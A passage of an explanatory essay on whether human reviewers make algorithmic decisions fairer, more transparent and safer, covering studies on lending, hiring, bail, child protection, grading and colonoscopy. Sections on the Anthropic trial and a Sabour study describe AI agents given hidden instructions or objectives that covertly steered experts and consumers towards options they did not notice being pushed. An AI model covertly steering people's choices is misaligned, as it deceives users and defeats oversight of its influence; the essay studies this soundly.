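The table shows two invented cases in which the tool flags applicants for refusal and an officer clears some of them.

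| | Group A refused | Group B refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: tool alone | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Officer clears 20% of A's flags and 10% of B's | 24% | 27% | 3 points |
| Case 2: tool alone | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Officer clears 10% of A's flags and 30% of B's | 22.5% | 28% | 5.5 points |

In the first case, the officer creates a disparity without directly harming anyone, since every override turns a refusal into a loan. The officer is unfair to applicants in group B by not giving them the same help, which is visible only by comparing the two groups.

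In the second case, the officer clears more of the group that the tool flags more often. Even an officer who cleared 20% of the flags in both groups would narrow the gap from 15 points to 12, although members of group B would still be 1.6 times as likely to be refused. Neither case shows whether the overrides were right. Narrowing the gap makes lending less accurate if the extra people cleared in group B go on to default, but both fairer and more accurate if the tool was wrong to flag them.

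### Reviewers who copy a biased machine

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, tested whether people correct a hiring system that prefers one race. The researchers recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom gave usable answers, and showed them CVs for jobs such as construction manager and housekeeper. Each shortlist had five male candidates, and participants had four minutes to pick three for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had about equally good work histories. The fifth was an unqualified decoy, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

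Without AI advice, participants chose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had milder biases, modelled on how real language models ranked CVs, participants favoured white candidates at rates that did not differ significantly from the AI's own. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them.

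Human review here removed about a tenth of the bias that would have resulted from following the most biased system automatically, which would have meant favouring the recommended group every time. But the reviewed decisions were still much more biased than those the same people had made alone, which showed almost no bias.

The experiment made the advice easy to follow. Participants had to fill three places from four equally good candidates, so they could use a recommendation as a tie-breaker without lowering the quality of the shortlist. Each participant also saw only four shortlists, too few to reveal a pattern with any certainty. Many workplace reviewers are in a similar position because they see one file at a time, whereas an auditor can compare hundreds.

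In an experiment for the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that they were as likely to follow a generic system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias by nationality. Making the system fairer therefore reduced some discrimination that human review had not prevented, but some of the reviewers' own prejudice remained.

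People can also fail to correct an unfair result even when they have all the information they need. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing whether each of the pupil's five answers was right or wrong. In the version with a harsh grade, four were right, so the fair grade was 8. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

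The study measured how far each teacher's revised grade was from the fair one. When the original grade was too harsh, the revised grade was 22% further from the fair one if teachers believed the original came from AI. When the original was too lenient, this belief made no significant difference. The study did not compare groups of pupils, so it measures unfairness to individuals rather than disparities between groups. But if an AI grader were harsh mainly towards one group, such as pupils who write in a second language, the same weaker correction of harsh AI grades would leave more of that disparity in place.

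### The same score, used differently

Reviewers can also add a disparity of their own by giving more weight to the machine's advice about one group than about another. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, looked for this among 554 members of the public, who each read profiles of 25 American defendants and predicted whether they would miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. Some saw a risk score and others did not. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated the score's influence:

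influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Here *r* is the score, *c* is the average prediction of people who did not see it, and *t* is the average prediction of people who saw it. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

When the score was lower than people's unaided predictions, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was about 26% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). Participants also predicted a value higher than the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

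Another cause, besides race, was that participants raised their predictions for people with more previous arrests and convictions, although the score already accounted for these. Black defendants had more arrests and convictions on average, so the double counting raised their predicted risk further. A loan officer makes the same mistake by marking down an applicant for a missed payment that has already lowered their credit score.

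The effect on the final predictions was modest. Where the score was higher than the unaided average, seeing it raised predictions by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the score also reduced false positives by about the same proportion for both groups. But people who saw it still wrongly predicted trouble for 18.3% of the Black defendants who caused none, compared with 9.0% of the white defendants who caused none.

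Judges in Kentucky applied the same advice unequally in real cases. From June 2011, state law recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges already had access to the risk scores, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the effect of adding a recommendation. Albright compared defendants whose scores qualified for the recommendation with those whose scores were too high, using about 142,000 cases from 2011 to 2013.

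The recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, judges had treated the two groups similarly at the same score. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so on this measure the judges' discretion produced most of the disparity.

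Most of the racial gap came from variation between judges, not from individual judges using the advice to favour white defendants. Judges who handled more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone. Once Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the recommendation, the racial gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A court that checked whether each judge treated Black and white defendants alike could therefore find little wrong while the disparity across the state grew.

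### Why a fair prediction may not lead to a fair decision

Withholding a person's group, such as sex or race, from a machine may not make the final decision fairer if reviewers bring their own beliefs. Gillis and colleagues proved this in a model of a reviewer who starts with a belief, sees a machine's prediction and adjusts. Leaving out sex or race ensures that a machine deciding alone treats two otherwise identical people the same, but when a reviewer makes the decision, the omission can preserve a difference that better information would have reduced.

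Suppose an officer believes that women default on 30% of their loans and otherwise identical men on 10%. The bank's records show 14% for women and 10% for men, and each sex makes up half the applicants. A tool that ignores sex predicts 12% for everybody. The officer expected an average of 20%, so the officer concludes that applicants in general are safer than that. If the officer gives the tool's prediction and the earlier belief equal weight, both estimates fall by 4 points, to 26% and 6%. The gap is still 20 points, because the tool gave no information about how women and men differ.

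A tool that uses sex predicts 14% for women and 10% for men. With the same weights, the officer now estimates 22% and 10%, and the gap shrinks to 12 points. In the simplest version of the model, the gap that remains is:

*w* × (gap in the records) + (1 − *w*) × (gap the person believed in)

Here *w* is the weight the person gives to the prediction. The more data the tool has, the larger *w* should be, and the closer the decision comes to the records. The blind tool does not change the believed gap, however much data it has.

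The result depends on the officer exaggerating the true difference between men's and women's default rates. If the officer had believed the rates were equal, the tool that used sex would have created a gap of 2 points where there was none. The records may also reflect past discrimination, and bringing decisions closer to them may then not make those decisions fairer. The law may forbid a lender to use sex at all. Gillis and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to leave out such facts.

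They also ran an experiment in which people estimated strangers' scores on a maths test from their age, sex and education. Participants saw the average score of similar test-takers, which either combined men and women or covered only the stranger's own sex. With the combined average, they gave women lower estimates than men overall, although women had done better. With separate averages, the difference almost disappeared. Participants misjudged how education and age relate to maths scores for each sex, but did not seem to mark women down directly. The results are preliminary, but they support the model's main point that testing a tool's fairness in isolation does not show how fair the decisions made with it will be.

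### Child protection and recruiting

The strongest evidence that people and a machine can be fairer together comes from a child protection agency in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, studied teams of about five social workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. In a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children, the researchers randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see.

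The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the scores, but they seem to have made better choices about which reports to investigate when they had the scores. Children whose reports were reviewed with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also lower for these children, and that difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

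Without the scores, the teams investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than for other children. Much of this gap involved Black children with low scores. When teams could see the scores, they investigated these children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no detectable rise in harm to them. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of this change is uncertain.

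Gaps in harm to children between groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and family income also appeared to shrink, by 50–80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in their use of a statistics program.

These comparisons show that the algorithm helped people, but they don't show whether people improved on the algorithm. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires some reports to be investigated whatever their score. Grimon and Mills instead calculated which children the teams would have investigated if they had chosen the 30% with the highest scores. This rule would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than social workers did without the scores. Workers who could see the scores came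 closer to equal rates than the rule did on all four comparisons, though some of the differences were imprecisely estimated.

The rule was easy to improve on because the algorithm used a family's history but not the new report. It could not distinguish a clear allegation of sexual abuse from a complaint that did not amount to neglect. A system that also read the report, as current language models can, would be a harder test of what the workers add.

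Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a similar tool for child protection calls before Colorado did. Grimon and Mills cite two evaluations that found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions once staff had the scores, but less clear effects on children's welfare. The evaluations roughly compared the periods before and after the tool was introduced, so other changes at the agency may have contributed. They also compared people who had the tool with people who did not, which doesn't show whether staff improved on the tool itself. The study Green cites, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, is better evidence that they did.

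One study of recruiting compares all three arrangements. Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could view or skip the list, then search the database themselves. They could not see candidates' names, photographs or sex. The researchers inferred many candidates' sex from their first names.

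If recruiters had simply contacted the people at the top of the AI's list, they would have contacted women in the database at 0.70 times the rate for men. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they looked at it first. The AI may have learned its preference for men from recruiters' choices in the years when they could still see names and photographs.

Recruiters who used the list corrected some of its imbalance. The ratio was 0.79 among the people they contacted from the list and 0.88 among those they chose from later searches, which were their most balanced choices. They may have noticed that the list was short of women and tried to compensate, although the study cannot show what they were thinking.

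Recruiters chose when to use the list, which weakens the comparison between 0.81 and 0.85 because the vacancies may have differed. The AI's lists were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70), so part of the advantage may have come from the jobs. The ratio also compares recruiters' choices with everyone in the database, not only those qualified for the job. A vacancy for an electrician will produce a low ratio even if the recruiter treats all qualified candidates alike.

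### Why review helped in some places and not others

These studies differ in many ways, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not prove them. Reviewers may help when they know something the machine does not. The Colorado social workers had the new report, and the Danish recruiters could search beyond the AI's list. The people in the Washington experiment, by contrast, had only a few CVs that the researchers had made equal.

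Reviewers can have the information they need and still not make a fair decision. The Greek teachers could work out the fair grade from the page in front of them, yet they corrected an unfair grade less fully when they thought that AI had set it. Extra facts can also make decisions less fair, as when Green and Chen's participants counted old convictions twice. In the study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, the 10% who beat the algorithm seem to have had the same kinds of extra facts as the other judges but used them differently.

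Incentives may matter too, but rewarding accuracy does not seem to be enough to make decisions fairer. Green and Chen paid participants a bonus of up to $2 for accurate predictions, but participants still gave the score more weight when it counted against Black defendants. In the Commission's experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A bank that rewards officers only for avoiding defaults can expect them to do the same. None of these experiments paid people to reduce a disparity, so they cannot show whether that would work.

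Training may also help reviewers make fairer decisions. Before the Colorado trial, social workers practised on examples in which they should not rely on the score. For instance, a child with no history might have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the report clearly alleges sexual abuse. Another child might have a high score because of a long history, even though the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. According to the EU Policy Lab, the professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for this kind of guidance on when to override. But the same trained staff handled both groups of families in Colorado, so the trial did not measure the training's effect.

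General familiarity with technology does not seem to make people more willing to challenge AI. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the Greek teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or felt confident with technology. Training about prejudice also has uncertain effects. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before they saw the CVs. They were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores did not help predict whom they chose.

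The remaining explanation is that a harsh grade hurts the pupil rather than the teacher, and a teacher who leaves it unchanged can hold the AI responsible. Goulas and colleagues analysed the teachers' answers and found that beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the extra deference to harsh grades. Such an analysis cannot rule out other causes, but it fits the finding that the AI label made no significant difference when the grade was too generous.

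Kentucky's judges faced a similar imbalance. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public blame, but if the judge detains someone needlessly, most of the harm falls on the defendant. A recommendation to release shifts some of the blame to the legislature. In the 2025 version of the paper, Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% in borderline cases. Such releases also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges can have learned little about them from the advice.

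This could explain the racial gap if the recommendation protected some judges better than others. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that those in more racially mixed areas may have felt that the recommendation gave them less protection from political blame. This is conjecture, since these judges may also have differed in experience or in how often people they released got into trouble.

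Banks also see only one of the two kinds of mistake a loan officer can make when reviewing a refusal. If the officer overrides the refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank records the loss under the officer's name. If the officer lets a wrong refusal stand, nobody at the bank finds out. An officer who is even slightly less sure about applicants from an unfamiliar group therefore has good reason to let their refusals stand, so rates that start at 30% for both groups can become 24% for the familiar group and 27% for the unfamiliar one. If a bank tests its tool by lending to a random sample of refused applicants, it could counter this by also showing officers the good borrowers they would have missed in each group.

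## Whether a human reviewer makes decisions more transparent

If a loan officer reviews each refusal, the bank can put the officer's name and reasons in the letter to the applicant. Whether that makes the decision more transparent depends on what the applicant wants to know.

The applicant may want to know how the bank reached the decision: which records it used, how the tool scored them and what the officer then did. They may want to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The letter may give unstable income as the reason, but if the officer simply followed a score that was low because of two old missed payments, a steadier income would not have changed the decision. Or they may want to know who is answerable, meaning who has to justify the decision, who can reverse it and who will bear the consequences if it was wrong.

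A human reviewer can make it clear who is responsible for a decision without making it clear how the decision was reached. When a tool refuses a case on its own, it might leave a complete log that investigators can test by rerunning the tool, but no named person answers for the refusal. If an officer signs the refusal, that officer answers for it, but the signature doesn't show how the tool produced its score. The officer's own explanation may not help either, because officers can sincerely give reasons that did not decide the case.

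### An agent whose preferences were random

People usually assume that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The paper it summarizes, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption on 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each participant used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity on the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommended either extending the service to all farms or ending it.

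*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical choices that participants had to make, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. Participants could measure crops per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. They could compare farms' output after adjusting for other differences, or compare how it changed over time. They could assess all member farms or only those using the service, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

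A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants suspected this, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Participants chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical choices. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so people who ignored it would have matched it 50% of the time. If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, these figures imply that the agent determined 72% of the choices. On the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured, and half of those choices (14% of the total) would match the agent by chance, which brings the total to 86%. The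 researchers also estimate the agent's effect at 72 percentage points.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other. But the agent stated its preference before the participant did on 77% of the choices, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). But the four analytical choices shape the estimate, and the cooperative's board had said how large a gain would justify the service. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A participant could therefore base the recommendation faithfully on the estimate even though the coins had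 largely determined the result.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Participants who left the agent out of their justifications were not necessarily being dishonest. People who have to justify a choice naturally give arguments for it, and an argument is no worse for having come from a machine. The agent may have persuaded many participants, who then believed what they wrote. But on most choices, participants would apparently have defended the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way. Their reasons therefore show why an option is defensible, but not why they picked it over the alternative.

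Any record that relies on a reviewer's own account, such as a written justification, a declaration of AI use or an interview after a complaint, could therefore miss the agent's influence. A search for errors would miss it too, since neither option was an error. Asking a second analyst may not help if both use the same model. When the researchers ran the agent without hidden instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so two teams could agree because of the model and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

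### How far the trial can be trusted

The sample of fifty people was small. The 15% who mentioned the agent were only seven or eight people, so the share in a larger group could plausibly be from 5% to 25%. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Almost a third of the participants had two years' experience or less, and farming was new to them. Developers do not normally instruct an agent to argue for one side, although the 91% figure shows that the agent has preferences even without such an instruction.

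Because the choices had no right answer, the trial cannot show that following the agent made the analysis worse. An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), did include worse options. In it, 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, where 79–87% of people still called these advisers helpful. Those people may have been aware of the influence, but a bank could not have detected the problem by asking whether they were satisfied.

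Participants in the Anthropic trial may have had good reason to rely on the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. The people who worked without AI had chosen to do so and may have differed in skill or effort, but the gap is large. An employer might well prefer a sound analysis done with AI to a flawed one done without it, even if the analyst forgets where an idea came from.

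People can use an agent without handing it most of the work, however. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less of the test.

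People also misreport their reasons when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students houses with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. A loan officer working without an AI tool is therefore not perfectly transparent either.

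### Reassurance from a brief review

A human reviewer can make a decision seem fairer even without explaining it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The experiments also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, according to a seminar announcement from NJB, a Dutch law journal.

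People considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. The participants were assessing other people's cases, and someone facing prison might care more about how long the judge spent on the file.

If the public reacts this way, an institution that wants only acceptance has little reason to pay for careful review. Chen and colleagues warn that nominal oversight could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Henning and Langenbach (2026) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons for public decisions can also reassure people. But a reason that did not decide the case can reassure an applicant without explaining the decision.

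Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare exaggerating human control over AI to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They think the word "loop" makes this easier because it has two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop usually means informing them without expecting them to act, whereas a person in an engineer's control loop sends instructions back to the machine. If an officer receives every refusal, a bank can truthfully say that the officer is in the loop and let customers assume that the officer controls the result.

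Nominal human review may even reduce what applicants can find out because, as Wilson and colleagues point out, the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling makes this limit harder to exploit, but applicants who cannot see how officers use the score will have trouble showing that the ruling applies to them.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, M. C. Elish called a person in an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues emphasise that blaming the person protects the system, because a company that can blame an operator can keep using faulty technology.

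Their main example is a March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. An Uber operator sat at the wheel, ready to take over, but the car had required nothing of them for 19 minutes before the crash. Its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying them, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a marked crossing. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but did not warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before, about the time a person takes to react.

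The operator was partly at fault. They had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and an attentive driver might have braked in time. But Uber had assigned the operator the kind of long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge had warned about, and accident investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. Only the operator was held criminally liable.

The investigators could reconstruct what the car did to a fraction of a second. This gave people an unusually full account of the crash, but it did not ensure that responsibility was assigned fairly. Similarly, a bank could keep perfect logs and still discipline an officer for missing a mistake in a file the officer had no time to read.

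A human reviewer can also make developers less careful. Chiodo and colleagues warn that developers may rely on the reviewer to catch mistakes while the reviewer relies on the system not to make them. The developers and the reviewer can then blame each other when something goes wrong.

### A trade-off between responsibility and explanation

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that a person's influence over a system has an unavoidable drawback. They start with involved interaction, in which the officer answers a series of questions from the tool. Each answer that matters creates a fork in the computation. Ten yes-or-no questions allow up to 1,024 paths, so nobody can predict from the design which path a particular application will take.

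They then equate predicting what a system will do with explaining what it has done. It follows that the more a person influences the system, the harder it is to explain how that person's input affected the result, and so to say who is responsible for it. If an officer only chooses what to do with a finished recommendation, the officer's contribution is easy to identify.

A decision that is hard to predict can still be explained afterwards. Before the officer answers the tool's questions, 1,024 paths may be open, but a log later shows which one the tool took. If the tool always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can test the effect of an answer, just like that of a fact in the file, by changing it and rerunning the tool. But if the new path leads to a question the officer never answered, the investigator has to guess the reply.

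The argument is stronger when applied to the officer, because nobody can rerun a person's decision. The tool's questions affect how the officer sees the case, and therefore how they answer later questions. A log of the Anthropic trial would show the agent's argument and the participant's subsequent choice, but not what the participant would have chosen without that argument. The coin flips showed the agent's overall influence on 200 choices, but not which ones it changed.

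The argument also depends on what needs explaining. An officer who answers questions along the way sees more of the tool's reasoning, which Chiodo and colleagues themselves count as a gain in transparency. An officer who receives only a final score has a role that is easy to describe, but may be unable to explain the decision. Involved interaction can therefore make a decision easier to understand while making it harder to divide the blame between the officer and the tool. This is a real drawback, but better logs can reduce it.

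Courts can also assign liability without a complete explanation. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2006 British case about workers who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had caused it, so the House of Lords made each employer pay damages in proportion to its share of the exposure time. Dividing liability between a bank and the developer of its tool would be harder, because there is no similarly simple measure of what each contributed. Sharing liability would still be fairer than placing all of it on the officer, which Chiodo and colleagues oppose unless the person was malicious or seriously negligent.

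### Records that would make a reviewer answerable

People who favour human review can reply that a person, unlike a tool, can face questions, hear an appeal and be penalised. Even if an officer's written reasons are unreliable, a manager can ask what the best argument for granting the loan was and what evidence would have changed the officer's mind. An officer who merely copied the tool may have no answer. Turner applies a similar test before signing an analysis. The analyst should be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives.

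The reply holds only under certain conditions. Questioning the officer reveals less if the tool has supplied the officer with good arguments. An appeal is useful only if the person hearing it can change the decision and reviews the file afresh. A penalty is fair only if the officer had the time, information and authority to decide differently. To check these conditions, a bank needs records that do not rely on the officer's memory.

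| Record | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's view before seeing the tool's answer | Whether the officer changed their mind | The officer may rush it or guess what the tool will recommend |
| Override rate | Whether review ever changes a decision | A low rate may mean that the tool is usually right |
| Time spent on each file | Whether the officer could have read it | An open file may be lying unread |
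| Alternatives considered | Whether the officer looked beyond the recommendation | The tool may have written the list |

These records are more informative together. Suppose an officer decides 200 randomly chosen files without seeing the tool's answers and disagrees with the tool on 24 of them, or 12%. On another 1,000 randomly chosen files, the officer sees the tool's answer first and overrides it on 10, or 1%. If the answers had no influence, the officer would have overridden about 120. The tool's advice therefore seems to have prevented about 110 disagreements, which the bank can work out without asking the officer. The comparison does not show whether the officer was right to defer, because the tool may have been correct in most of those cases.

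Recording a reviewer's first view is harder when a person works with an agent for an hour, because the agent can influence dozens of small choices before there is a result to review. KIberblick suggests that people note which way they lean before they prompt the agent, ask it for the best case against its recommendation, and record which alternatives they checked themselves. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's opinion first or present the strongest argument for each option. In the study by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors often abandoned correct first answers, so recording the reviewer's first view may be better for detecting deference to the AI than for preventing it.

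Wilson and colleagues want researchers to survey reviewers about how often they override AI and to observe them at work. The results would be more useful to applicants if banks also had to publish their own override rates. But if managers punish low override rates, officers can raise theirs by overriding at random, so an auditor would also have to check whether the overrides correct mistakes.

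## Whether people can keep up with fast and capable systems

A loan officer may have the authority to overrule a tool but lack the time to read the file, the attention to notice a rare mistake or the skill to recognise one. A bank can give its officers more time for each file by hiring more of them. A lack of attention or skill is harder to solve this way, because working with a reliable system may itself reduce both.

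### Seconds per decision

Suppose an officer has to review 400 of the tool's decisions in an eight-hour day. Without any breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each. In that time, the officer could check that the income on the form matches the payslip, but could not phone the applicant to ask why their income fell. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one officer can do 48 a day, and the bank needs nine officers to review all 400.

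*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four small workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, mistakes the AI seemed prone to, or tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing easy and enjoyable tests makes the work more bearable but is unlikely to lead a reviewer to the errors.

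The best-known case of hurried review comes from American health insurance, where many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors employed by the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test, and former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

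Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply that July, Cigna (2023) said that the software only matched codes and was not AI, that it covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. Cigna also said that it paid most of the claims automatically and that the refusals made up less than 1% of all its claims.

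These points limit the harm the refusals could have done, but they don't explain what a doctor can review in 1.2 seconds. The documents do not show how many refusals were wrong. The doctor's signature adds almost nothing to accuracy if matching codes is nearly always right, and it protects nobody if the matching is often wrong. Cigna's own choice also left its doctors short of time. According to ProPublica, the company used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them, and the software made them cheap to refuse.

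### Four mistakes a day

If the loan tool is wrong in 1% of cases, an officer who reviews 400 files a day will see about four mistakes, or one every two hours. Agreeing with the tool is correct for the other 396 files, which reinforces the habit of agreeing. An officer who accepted every decision unread would be right 99% of the time, so a manager who looked only at accuracy might never notice. As Bainbridge pointed out, even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

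Giving the officer more time per file does not solve this problem and may make it worse. At 48 files a day, the same officer would encounter a mistake only about every two days. A more accurate tool also makes mistakes rarer. With an error rate of 0.1%, the officer would encounter one about every four weeks at that pace.

### Colonoscopy without the software

An officer who relies on a tool for years may also forget how to judge an application without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on.

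The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

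The doctors had also become busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that haste or tiredness could explain the study's result, and doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

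Other doctors accept the result but dispute the word "deskilling". In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the ability to work without AI, and recommend regular sessions with the software off. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not settle the question.

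A later trial in Norway did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's results changed significantly from before the AI period to after it, but the less experienced doctors may have improved with practice over the two years, which could hide a loss.

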